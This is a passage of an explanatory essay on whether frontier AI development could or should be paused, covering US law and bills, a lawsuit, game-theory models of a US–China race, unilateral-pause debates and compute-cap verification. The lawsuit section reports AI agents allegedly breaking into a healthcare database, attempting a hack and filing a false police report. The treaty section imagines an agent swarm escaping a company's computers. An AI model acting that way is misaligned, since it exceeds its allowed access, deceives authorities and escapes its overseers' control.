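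Nobody can measure the risk well enough to enforce such a limit. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended in 2024 that companies use risk limits to help decide which capabilities should trigger precautions, rather than rely on the limits directly. Under the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, developers should state how much risk they would accept, but they choose the level themselves. A developer that also estimates its own risk therefore decides both what must be proved and whether it has been proved.

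### How American law allots the burden

No US law requires developers to prove that a frontier model is safe. Laws in states such as California and New York mainly require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but don't require them to show that those procedures are sufficient. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that modest laws of this kind have passed while stricter ones failed.

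Federal practice has gone further than the law. An executive order set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, which the Center for American Progress argues already works like government approval. OpenAI limited one launch to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released GPT-5.6 widely only after the Trump administration agreed in July 2026. In August, five Democratic senators criticised the "opaque standards" of the reviews (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In practice, developers therefore have to satisfy the government, but outsiders can't tell what developers have to show.

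In June, Amodei proposed a clearer system, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. An approved outside body would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

Anthropic's framework splits the burden of proof. Its rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act if a company's reports were missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access. This resembles "no data, no market". But if the reports and evaluation met these requirements, the agency could act only after someone found a significant risk. The framework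 also offers lawmakers ways to limit the agency, such as barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk or requiring it to go to court.

Anthropic's next draft put even more of the burden on the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), officials could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A danger that builds up over several generations of AI would rarely look imminent until it was too late. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says it would arguably be legally harder to stop a dangerous model under this draft than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).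 In his November essay, Amodei then asked for a much stronger law.

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals to consider. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
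| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Get approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Meet safety standards set by the government |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act is closest to modern drug law because developers could not release a model without approval. The FRONTIER Act leaves more of the burden of proof with the government, which would have to find a model dangerous before stopping it. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises an earlier version of the bill for letting licensed specialists judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate. This uses their expertise but also gives private organisations a lot of control over the standard of proof.

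The SAFE AI Act would do the most to put the burden on developers. Celeste Maloy, its one Republican sponsor, said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow, and so in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of the Act's rules would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government would rely mainly on emergency orders. Under the test Jacobs describes, officials would themselves have to find a "serious and immediate danger" to issue one.

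These bills would require evaluation, and in two cases approval or compliance with a standard, but none would require proof that a model could never cause extinction. They are therefore much closer to Amodei's position than to PauseAI's. How strict they would be depends on standards that nobody has written yet. In September, a coalition told senators in a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that the government should set those standards, because AI companies "cannot be trusted" to do it.

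The default also matters if an evaluator runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require a federal evaluation before release but let the developer go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. The American drug law of 1938 had the same weakness. If the agency were understaffed, the framework would let models be released before their evaluations were finished, whereas the MONITOR Act would hold them up. The framework therefore risks more dangerous releases, and the Act risks more needless delays.

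### The lawsuit of November 2026

Anyone who wants a court to stop AI development today has to prove their case. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, tried this on 12 November when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

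Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites real events, beginning with the attack on Hugging Face. It also alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

In an ordinary civil case, plaintiffs must show that their claims are more likely than not to be true. Under this law, private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits have to persuade a judge that the companies are breaking the law and that halting their most advanced work is the right remedy, but they don't have to prove that extinction is likely. Evidence of past break-ins may be enough to win an order for better security, but a halt on all frontier development would be much harder to win. Any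 gap in the evidence counts against the nonprofits, whereas the Wingspread statement would put the burden of proof on the companies.

The companies also hold most of the evidence, including unreleased models, test results and records of what went wrong. That is a good practical reason to make them carry more of the burden of proof. If the case survives its early stages, the plaintiffs can ask the court to make the companies hand over some of those records, which could help regulators and the public assess the danger even if the court refuses to order a halt.

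## Whether rivals would gain from a pause

An act of Congress or a court order would bind developers in the United States but not a laboratory in Beijing. Many people who take the danger of AI seriously oppose a pause for this reason. They expect that careful developers would stop and careless ones would go on to build the same technology.

### The objection from competition

Amodei makes this objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, so if one company refused to build it, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He does not see how anyone could persuade them to stop, given the money and military power at stake and the lack of a meaningful way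 to enforce a deal.

Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people in a data centre, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and ten times as fast as everyone outside. A state that commanded them might overpower every other state. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reports his view that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and quotes him as saying "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". If he is right, a democracy that paused alone would risk its freedom without becoming any safer, because someone else would still build the AI it feared.

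Permanent subjection to a dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, and a pause that led to it would fail Steel's consistency test. Supporters of the precautionary principle therefore can't dismiss this risk as an ordinary drawback of caution.

The same argument applies to companies. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that safety measures take time and money, which a company can spare only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused, the others would catch up and companies would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

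Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, strengthen the commercial objection because Chinese companies release many of the best ones. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American ones. After reports of possible American restrictions appeared, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed the idea. If only American developers paused, the most capable model in the world might soon be an open-weight one, with safeguards that anyone could remove.

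But customers pay for more than speed. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Amodei to slow down if he wanted to and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He argued that after the attack on Hugging Face, it was "simply good business" to give up some raw power for reliability. He has a point about short delays, since OpenAI's customers waited only a few extra weeks when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that stopped for years would find it much harder to keep its customers.

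The Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) endorses Sacks's advice and objects that slowing AI jointly with China would give up America's lead. These positions are hard to reconcile, because American companies would lose more of their lead by stopping alone than by slowing down together with Chinese ones.

The value of the lead is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Military power also depends on factories, energy, engineers and allies, so a slightly better model might add little to it. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

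### A game between two states

Game theory can show how much this last question matters. Suppose two states each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 4 points. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if both race, each gets 5. If anyone races, there is also a chance *p* of a catastrophe that costs each state 100 points, so each loses 100*p* on average. The numbers are invented. The table shows what a state gets from each choice:

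| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | −100*p* |
| Race | 10 − 100*p* | 5 − 100*p* |

If the other state races, it is always better to race too. The danger is the same either way, and racing brings 5 more points. The best response to a state that pauses depends on *p*:

- **Below 1%**, both states prefer racing together to pausing together, so there is no deal to make.
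- **Between 1% and 6%**, both would be better off with a joint pause, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. At 3%, for example, racing together gives each state 2 points instead of 4, but a state that broke a joint pause would get 7. This is the well-known prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause is worthless here unless somebody can punish a state for breaking it.
- **Above 6%**, a state that broke a joint pause would do worse than one that kept to it. The pause is therefore stable if each state trusts the other, but if they expect each other to race, both will race.

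When *p* is 10%, each state gains 4 points if both pause and loses 5 if both race. But a state that pauses alone loses 10, so each needs some confidence that the other will pause too. Pausing is the better choice if the chance that the other state will pause is above 5/(100*p* − 1). This threshold is about 56% when *p* is 10% and 26% when *p* is 20%, so the more dangerous the states think AI is, the less they have to trust each other.

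The outcome therefore depends on what each state believes about the risk and how far it trusts its rival. If American officials put *p* at 10% and Chinese officials put it at 3%, for example, China would race whatever the United States did, so the United States would race too. By their own estimates, both would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so a treaty with real penalties could suit them.

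The model treats the two states as equals and ignores companies. Each state chooses once, without seeing what the other does, whereas real governments can start with small steps, watch each other and retaliate. The model also assumes that AI is no safer after a pause than before, and that the danger is the same no matter which state races or whether both do.

If two racing states push each other into neglecting safety, it can make sense for one to pause alone. In this game, a state should do so if that reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. For example, if the chance is 20% when both race and 12% when only one does, a state loses 12 points on average by pausing alone and 15 by joining the race.

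### How a race affects safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of corner-cutting in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take. Care makes the AI more likely to be safe but slows the team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins.

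"Racing to the Precipice" found that a disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry.

In a simple case, two teams know each other's skill. If the leader takes too much care, the follower can overtake it by taking less. The most care the leader can take without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. A care level of 1 guarantees a safe AI. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the AI has a 30% chance of being safe. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the chance rises to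 60%.

This gives some support to Amodei and Decker, because a leader with a bigger lead can afford to take more care. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, so efforts to stay ahead can backfire if they make the rivals more hostile. The finding about information concerns how skilled the teams are, and the model doesn't include an agreement that inspectors could check, so the finding isn't an argument against inspecting laboratories during a pause. The model also assumes that whoever builds the first powerful AI wins everything, which may be false.

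### What China has said and done

Amodei's September essay gave Chinese officials a chance to say whether they might slow down, but in it he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as fresh evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted that China's cooperation was needed while openly seeking to widen the American lead. The foreign ministry said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI.

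Four days later, Global Times argued that the American companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules. It noted that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion from investors and had committed to spending more than that on Amazon's computing services over ten years. The criticism is fair because Anthropic says the industry should slow down, though it could use much of that computing power to serve customers or do safety research.

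These responses attack a slowdown that would keep China behind, and the newspaper accepts that "legitimate safety concerns" need global discussion. The responses don't reveal much about whether China would join a pause on equal terms, because a government might respond like this whether it thought AI was harmless or feared AI and distrusted the United States.

China then proposed export controls of its own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft from 16 October that covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies could still offer foreigners access through websites and apps, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft is good evidence that Beijing is willing to restrict its AI companies, which a pause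 would require. But the rules don't limit what those companies develop at home, so they are poor evidence that Beijing wants to slow them down.

The US–China hotline for AI incidents is a more hopeful sign. For example, one government could use it to tell the other that a swarm of agents has escaped from a company's computers, before anyone mistakes it for a military attack. A hotline is useful even between governments that distrust each other, but it doesn't require either to give anything up. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

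How long the United States could safely pause without China depends on how far ahead it is. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI into a single index of capabilities. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) used this index to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October, with American models. Kimi scored 162, a level an American model had first passed on 23 April, so it was about six months behind. The true gap may be larger, because American companies have held back some of their newest models.

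Abu Baker concludes that a delay of about a month would not put the American lead at risk, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to agree to it. That seems right. Even the 60 to 90 day waits that Amodei wants the law to require would probably fit within a six-month lead, because each would slow research by less than its full length. A pause of several years would outlast that lead, so Lifland, who wants a slowdown that long, thinks an agreement with China would probably be necessary.

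A pause might also shrink the American lead by less than the length of the pause. Chinese developers can learn from American models, partly through distillation (training one model on the answers of another). If American companies stopped releasing better models, their rivals would have less to copy.

### Whether chip controls help or hinder an agreement

Amodei's January essay proposes that democracies deny authoritarian states advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, giving the democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. He says these controls "appear to mostly just work". The six-month gap is consistent with that, although it also shows that the controls haven't kept Chinese developers far from the frontier.

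The controls could make China either more or less likely to keep to a joint pause. A state with few advanced chips gains less by breaking an agreement. In the game above, if the controls reduced China's reward for racing alone from 10 points to 6, China would keep to a joint pause whenever *p* was above 2%, rather than 6%.

But a pause that froze China in second place, with the controls still in force, would also be worth less to China. If it were worth 1 point instead of 4, and racing alone were still worth 10, China would keep to the pause only when *p* was above 9%. With both changes together the threshold is 5%, so in this example the controls help very slightly. They could easily do more harm than good once we count the distrust they cause, which the commerce ministry's response illustrates. Over time they also encourage China to make its own chips, and the United States would then lose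 its influence over the supply.

The controls are therefore likely to help most if the United States offers to relax them in return for a pause it can verify. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it has less reason to negotiate. The danger of relaxing them is that China could use the extra chips to race ahead later, and the size of that risk depends largely on whether inspectors could tell how China was using the chips.

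Lifland wants the United States to pause before negotiating, partly to show China that it is serious. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. The sequence is sensible, but Chinese officials might suspect that the United States had planned to slow China down from the start.

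### Whether one laboratory should stop alone

People who fear AI also disagree about whether a single laboratory should stop without waiting for its rivals. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the name "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA) to the view that companies, countries and individual employees who take the danger seriously should stop now, whatever anybody else does. Alexander would like a worldwide pause, but he argued against SURA.

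*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's reasoning before criticising it. Alexander thinks a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, would be best but probably won't happen, so people should also prepare for Plan C. In Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment stay ahead of the others. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they pause together and use their lead to make one system safe, then release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. Alexander thinks SURA would ruin Plan C, which can't work if the careful companies have already dropped out.

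Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks reasonable forms of resignation and public warning probably improve the chances of both plans. He also puts the burden of proof on the builders, saying that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C is almost the same as ordinary racing. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he compares it with the cruder view that America must simply win. In both cases, people who believe they are the good guys conclude that they have to build a dangerous technology first. The other side can reason the same way, and if everyone does, they all race. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also expects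 Plan C to create mistrust even among the careful companies.

That is a serious problem for a plan that needs those companies to pause together. But Buterin also wants wider access to open-weight AI, which would let more people compete. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, adding competitors can make a disaster more likely.

Plan C also needs a lead long enough to be useful. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. If the leading American companies paused together, their lead might be the six months they have over China. That could be enough to fix a known fault, but Lifland thinks alignment research needs many years.

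Alexander replied to Buterin with a series of comparisons, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander hates war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender. He would like a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons but doesn't think any country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. In one of the comparisons Pace offers instead, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

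Alexander's comparisons work if the main danger is what a rival would do with AI, because a country's own nuclear weapons don't launch without an order. If the main danger is losing control of AI, Pace's comparisons are better, because good intentions don't make an uncontrollable system safe. Someone can accept Alexander's view of nuclear weapons and still reject Plan C if they think a careful company is nearly as likely as a careless one to lose control of its AI.

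Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, says he is not confident whether it is moral to build such a technology because you could do it more safely than the competition. But he thinks anyone who takes on that job must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Häggström goes further, arguing that people on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally. He criticises Amodei for proposing waits of 60 to 90 days while being unwilling to adopt them unless competitors do too.

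Irving (2026) gives the best version of a unilateral pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A company would stop its capabilities research, define the pause in its own terms and invite others to join. Its staff would work on alignment and existing products during the pause, and it would resume if nobody followed. Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a much weaker version. He also doubts that having companies promise to pause if others do would be simpler, because they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions.

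The two-player game shows why the right to resume matters. Suppose *p* is 10% and both sides are racing. If one stops and the other follows, each gains 9 points compared with racing. If the other doesn't follow and the first side can't resume, the first side loses 5 points, so stopping is worthwhile only if the rival has more than about a 36% chance of following. If the first side can resume and loses only 1 point in a failed attempt, a chance of just over 10% is enough.

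A conditional pause would also be stronger evidence of danger than another open letter, because companies rarely give up revenue for no reason. If the pause persuaded rivals that the risk was above 6%, they would have their own reason to keep to a joint pause. Irving's proposal therefore seems better than stopping forever or racing until the last moment, at least for a company that can tolerate a delay of a few weeks or months. With several rivals, though, one company's pause does little unless most of the others follow.

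### Rivalry over mirror life

Rivalry is a much weaker argument against banning mirror life. A mirror bacterium would be a poor weapon, since it might spread back to the country that released it, and nobody has a profitable use for one. The first state to make a mirror cell might gain some prestige and perhaps cheaper drugs, but other states would lose very little by abstaining. A rival's attempt to build one would give a state no reason to do the same, so it could adopt a ban without trusting others to comply.

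The ban would still have to cover every country with a capable laboratory, because one escape could harm them all. A halt to all synthetic biology would be more like a pause on AI, because countries that carried on could sell medicines and crops to those that stopped.

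## Whether a full pause could be defined, checked and enforced

Governments that wanted a pause would have to agree on what it forbade, find anyone who broke it, stop them, and decide when work could resume. Nearly every detailed proposal for pausing AI starts with computer chips.

### Why proposals count compute

Ideally, a pause would forbid any AI capable enough to be dangerous. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a rule that applied only afterwards might come too late. A limit on training compute is more practical because developers have to plan their compute in advance. As a rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion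 tokens of training data therefore takes about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

Training on that scale usually takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the high-speed memory. Inspectors at a handful of factories could count new AI chips as they were made.

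Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while running a copy takes only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Most proposals therefore restrict training and let people keep using existing models.

They disagree widely about where to set the limit. Of the four caps that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the lowest is 10²⁴ FLOP and the two highest are 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The highest caps would have left developers some room for larger runs, while the lowest would have stopped many ordinary runs too.

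### The draft agreement of November 2025

The lowest cap comes from four researchers at MIRI, who wrote out a complete treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with three levels of control:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, nobody may train a model. For further training of a model that already exists, the limit is 10²³.
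- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, developers report the run beforehand and show inspectors their code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10²² FLOP**, developers need no permission.

The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, and a technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

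The limit on the size of unmonitored clusters helps enforce the limit on training compute. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could do little forbidden training in a reasonable time.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the frontier because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues also admit that governments lacked the political will for such a treaty.

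### Finding hidden chips

Counting new chips is easier than finding the ones already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to their owners. Many of the others probably belong to known companies, but perhaps a million have no owner that outsiders can identify. Even when the owner is known, the location may still be unknown. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips.

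A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and fits in a small building, but it usually needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of that size. In one test on satellite images, software recognised every data centre above ten megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.

The table compares how easy a cluster is to find with how quickly it could break a cap. The times are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format.

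| H100s in the cluster | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very hard to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Good, unless somebody hides it well | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Much lower | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Low, since it fits in a shipping container | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | No duty to declare it | 2 years | 200 years |

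A state that hid 10,000 H100s could match one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about four months. Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is trying to hide them. Monitors would therefore need sales records, spies and whistleblowers as well as satellite images. Those sources would make it risky to attempt a secret project big enough to overtake the frontier quickly, but a smaller, slower one might well escape notice.

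Inspectors have a better chance inside declared facilities, where they could measure power use, install cameras and rerun samples of the work that operators say they did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which inspectors keep a coded, time-stamped record of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator can later show that its declared work matches the record without giving inspectors the data itself, but the method does not help them find undeclared chips.

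Chips that can securely report their own location or use would reduce the need for inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expected reliable versions to take two to five years. If inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing, their draft requires the owner to switch it off. This is a dependable last resort, but it would also cut off people using the cluster for permitted work.

### A cap that permits more every year

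The main weakness of a compute cap is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a developer would need only 1/27 of the original compute, so a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would permit a model as capable as one that first took 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To keep restricting the same capabilities, governments would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

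Estimates of the yearly rate vary a lot, and small differences add up quickly:

| Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | What a 10²⁵ cap permits after three years |
|---|---|
| Twofold | A model that first took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Threefold | A model that first took 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Sixfold | A model that first took 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Tenfold | A model that first took 10²⁸ FLOP |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability and reaches a median of about ten, but its individual estimates range from two to 400, and it calls the method "quite unreliable". Barnett cites estimates as high as 60.

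The gains also seem to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that methods saving a lot of compute in large training runs may save little in small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might have improved efficiency only twentyfold, or about 35% a year. This offers limited reassurance, because 16 H100s can do 10¹⁶ operations in under a second. Still, the finding suggests that gains could slow if a pause kept all training small.

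Inspection also gets harder as the compute needed to train a given model falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model which took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Satellites can usually find the larger cluster but often can't find the smaller one. If compute needs kept falling at the same rate for five years, 16 H100s could finish in about ten months a training run that would have taken them 200 years at the start. Governments would then have to monitor much smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually ordinary computers.

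A compute cap could therefore work well for a year or two, even if research continued freely. For a pause of a decade or more, as the MIRI researchers want, governments would also have to slow the research.

### Restricting research

The draft agreement would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also ban work on better AI chips and on methods that spread a training run across many small clusters. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

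Such a ban would be much harder to check than a limit on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have produced about half the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s. The draft lets anyone own 16 without declaring them. But researchers usually need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at full scale, and those are easier to notice.

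Inspectors could watch people as well as machines. Scher thinks at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. He lists 28 ways to monitor or discourage forbidden research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, sting operations, lie detectors and software that records what employees do on their work computers. Some are not ready to use, and Scher accepts that some may prove undesirable.

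A ban could do a lot of good without catching everyone, because most companies and scientists obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses informally that frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, the compute needed to reach a given capability would take a decade to fall to a third, even at the 10% level, so the cap would last much longer.

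That estimate assumes people do the research. If an AI system can do it, a small group with a copy could do the work of many of the scientists who had stopped. This is a strong argument for pausing before AI automates AI research, and it makes existing models a serious problem for any pause that starts later.

### Models that already exist

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, or without ever releasing it. For example, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept using the base model. Under a ban on releases, a company could still use its strongest system to design the next one. Even under a ban on large training runs, it could use the system to look for more efficient methods and apply them once the pause ended. A full pause would therefore have to restrict some uses inside companies, and inspectors would need to see what companies were using their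 models for.

If a company were ordered to delete a dangerous model, compliance would be hard to verify. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Even a company that deleted every copy might have no way to prove it to a rival government.

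Governments can do even less about weights that a developer has already published. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running them, so their draft limits only further training. That limit, 10²³ FLOP, would be hard to enforce because 16 H100s could reach it in about ten weeks.

Chinese developers release open-weight models only about six months behind the American frontier, so each year of delay leaves more capable models in circulation when a pause begins. This doesn't matter much if those models are harmless. Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips and requiring companies to report new capabilities now, even if they haven't decided whether to pause. This is good advice for anyone who thinks a pause might one day be necessary, because the burden is small and without these measures governments may discover too late that a pause is impossible.

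### What would follow a breach

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country that suspects a secret project can request an inspection at short notice, and the host then has 24 hours to let inspectors in. But every member of the executive council must consent to the request. At first the only members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse this kind of inspection, although none has ever taken place. Under the MIRI draft, each country would instead rely on its own spies to watch the other, which may be realistic but gives both less reassurance than the rest of the treaty suggests.

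Penalties would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft lets countries sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy its data centre, and other members would agree not to treat this as an act of aggression. These threats might deter a small country, but they are much less credible against China or the United States, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

Of those two, the threat to resume development is more believable. It works only if a country discovers the breach early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time available to do so shrinks during a pause. Gan supposes that one country is six months behind and would need a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. If computing power doubles every six months, a secret project started two years into the pause would have 16 times as much as one started at the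 beginning. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so the project's own research would go about four times as fast, and it could catch up in under six months.

As the time to respond gets shorter, each country has to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's main example, the cost becomes too high after about 19 months. The agreement can last 25.5 months if both sides also do safety research that the other can verify. Halving the cost of monitoring, without that research, would let the agreement last about 32 months, while doubling the cost would make it fail from the start.

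The exact months depend on numbers that Gan chose to illustrate the model, so they are not forecasts. But the more chips countries add during a pause, the more quickly they could break it. The draft agreement partly deals with this by banning research on better AI chips and allowing limits on how many chips factories make each year. Those limits would be expensive for chipmakers and for everyone who wants to run existing models, but a pause of several years would probably need them.

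### Whether enforcement needs a surveillance state

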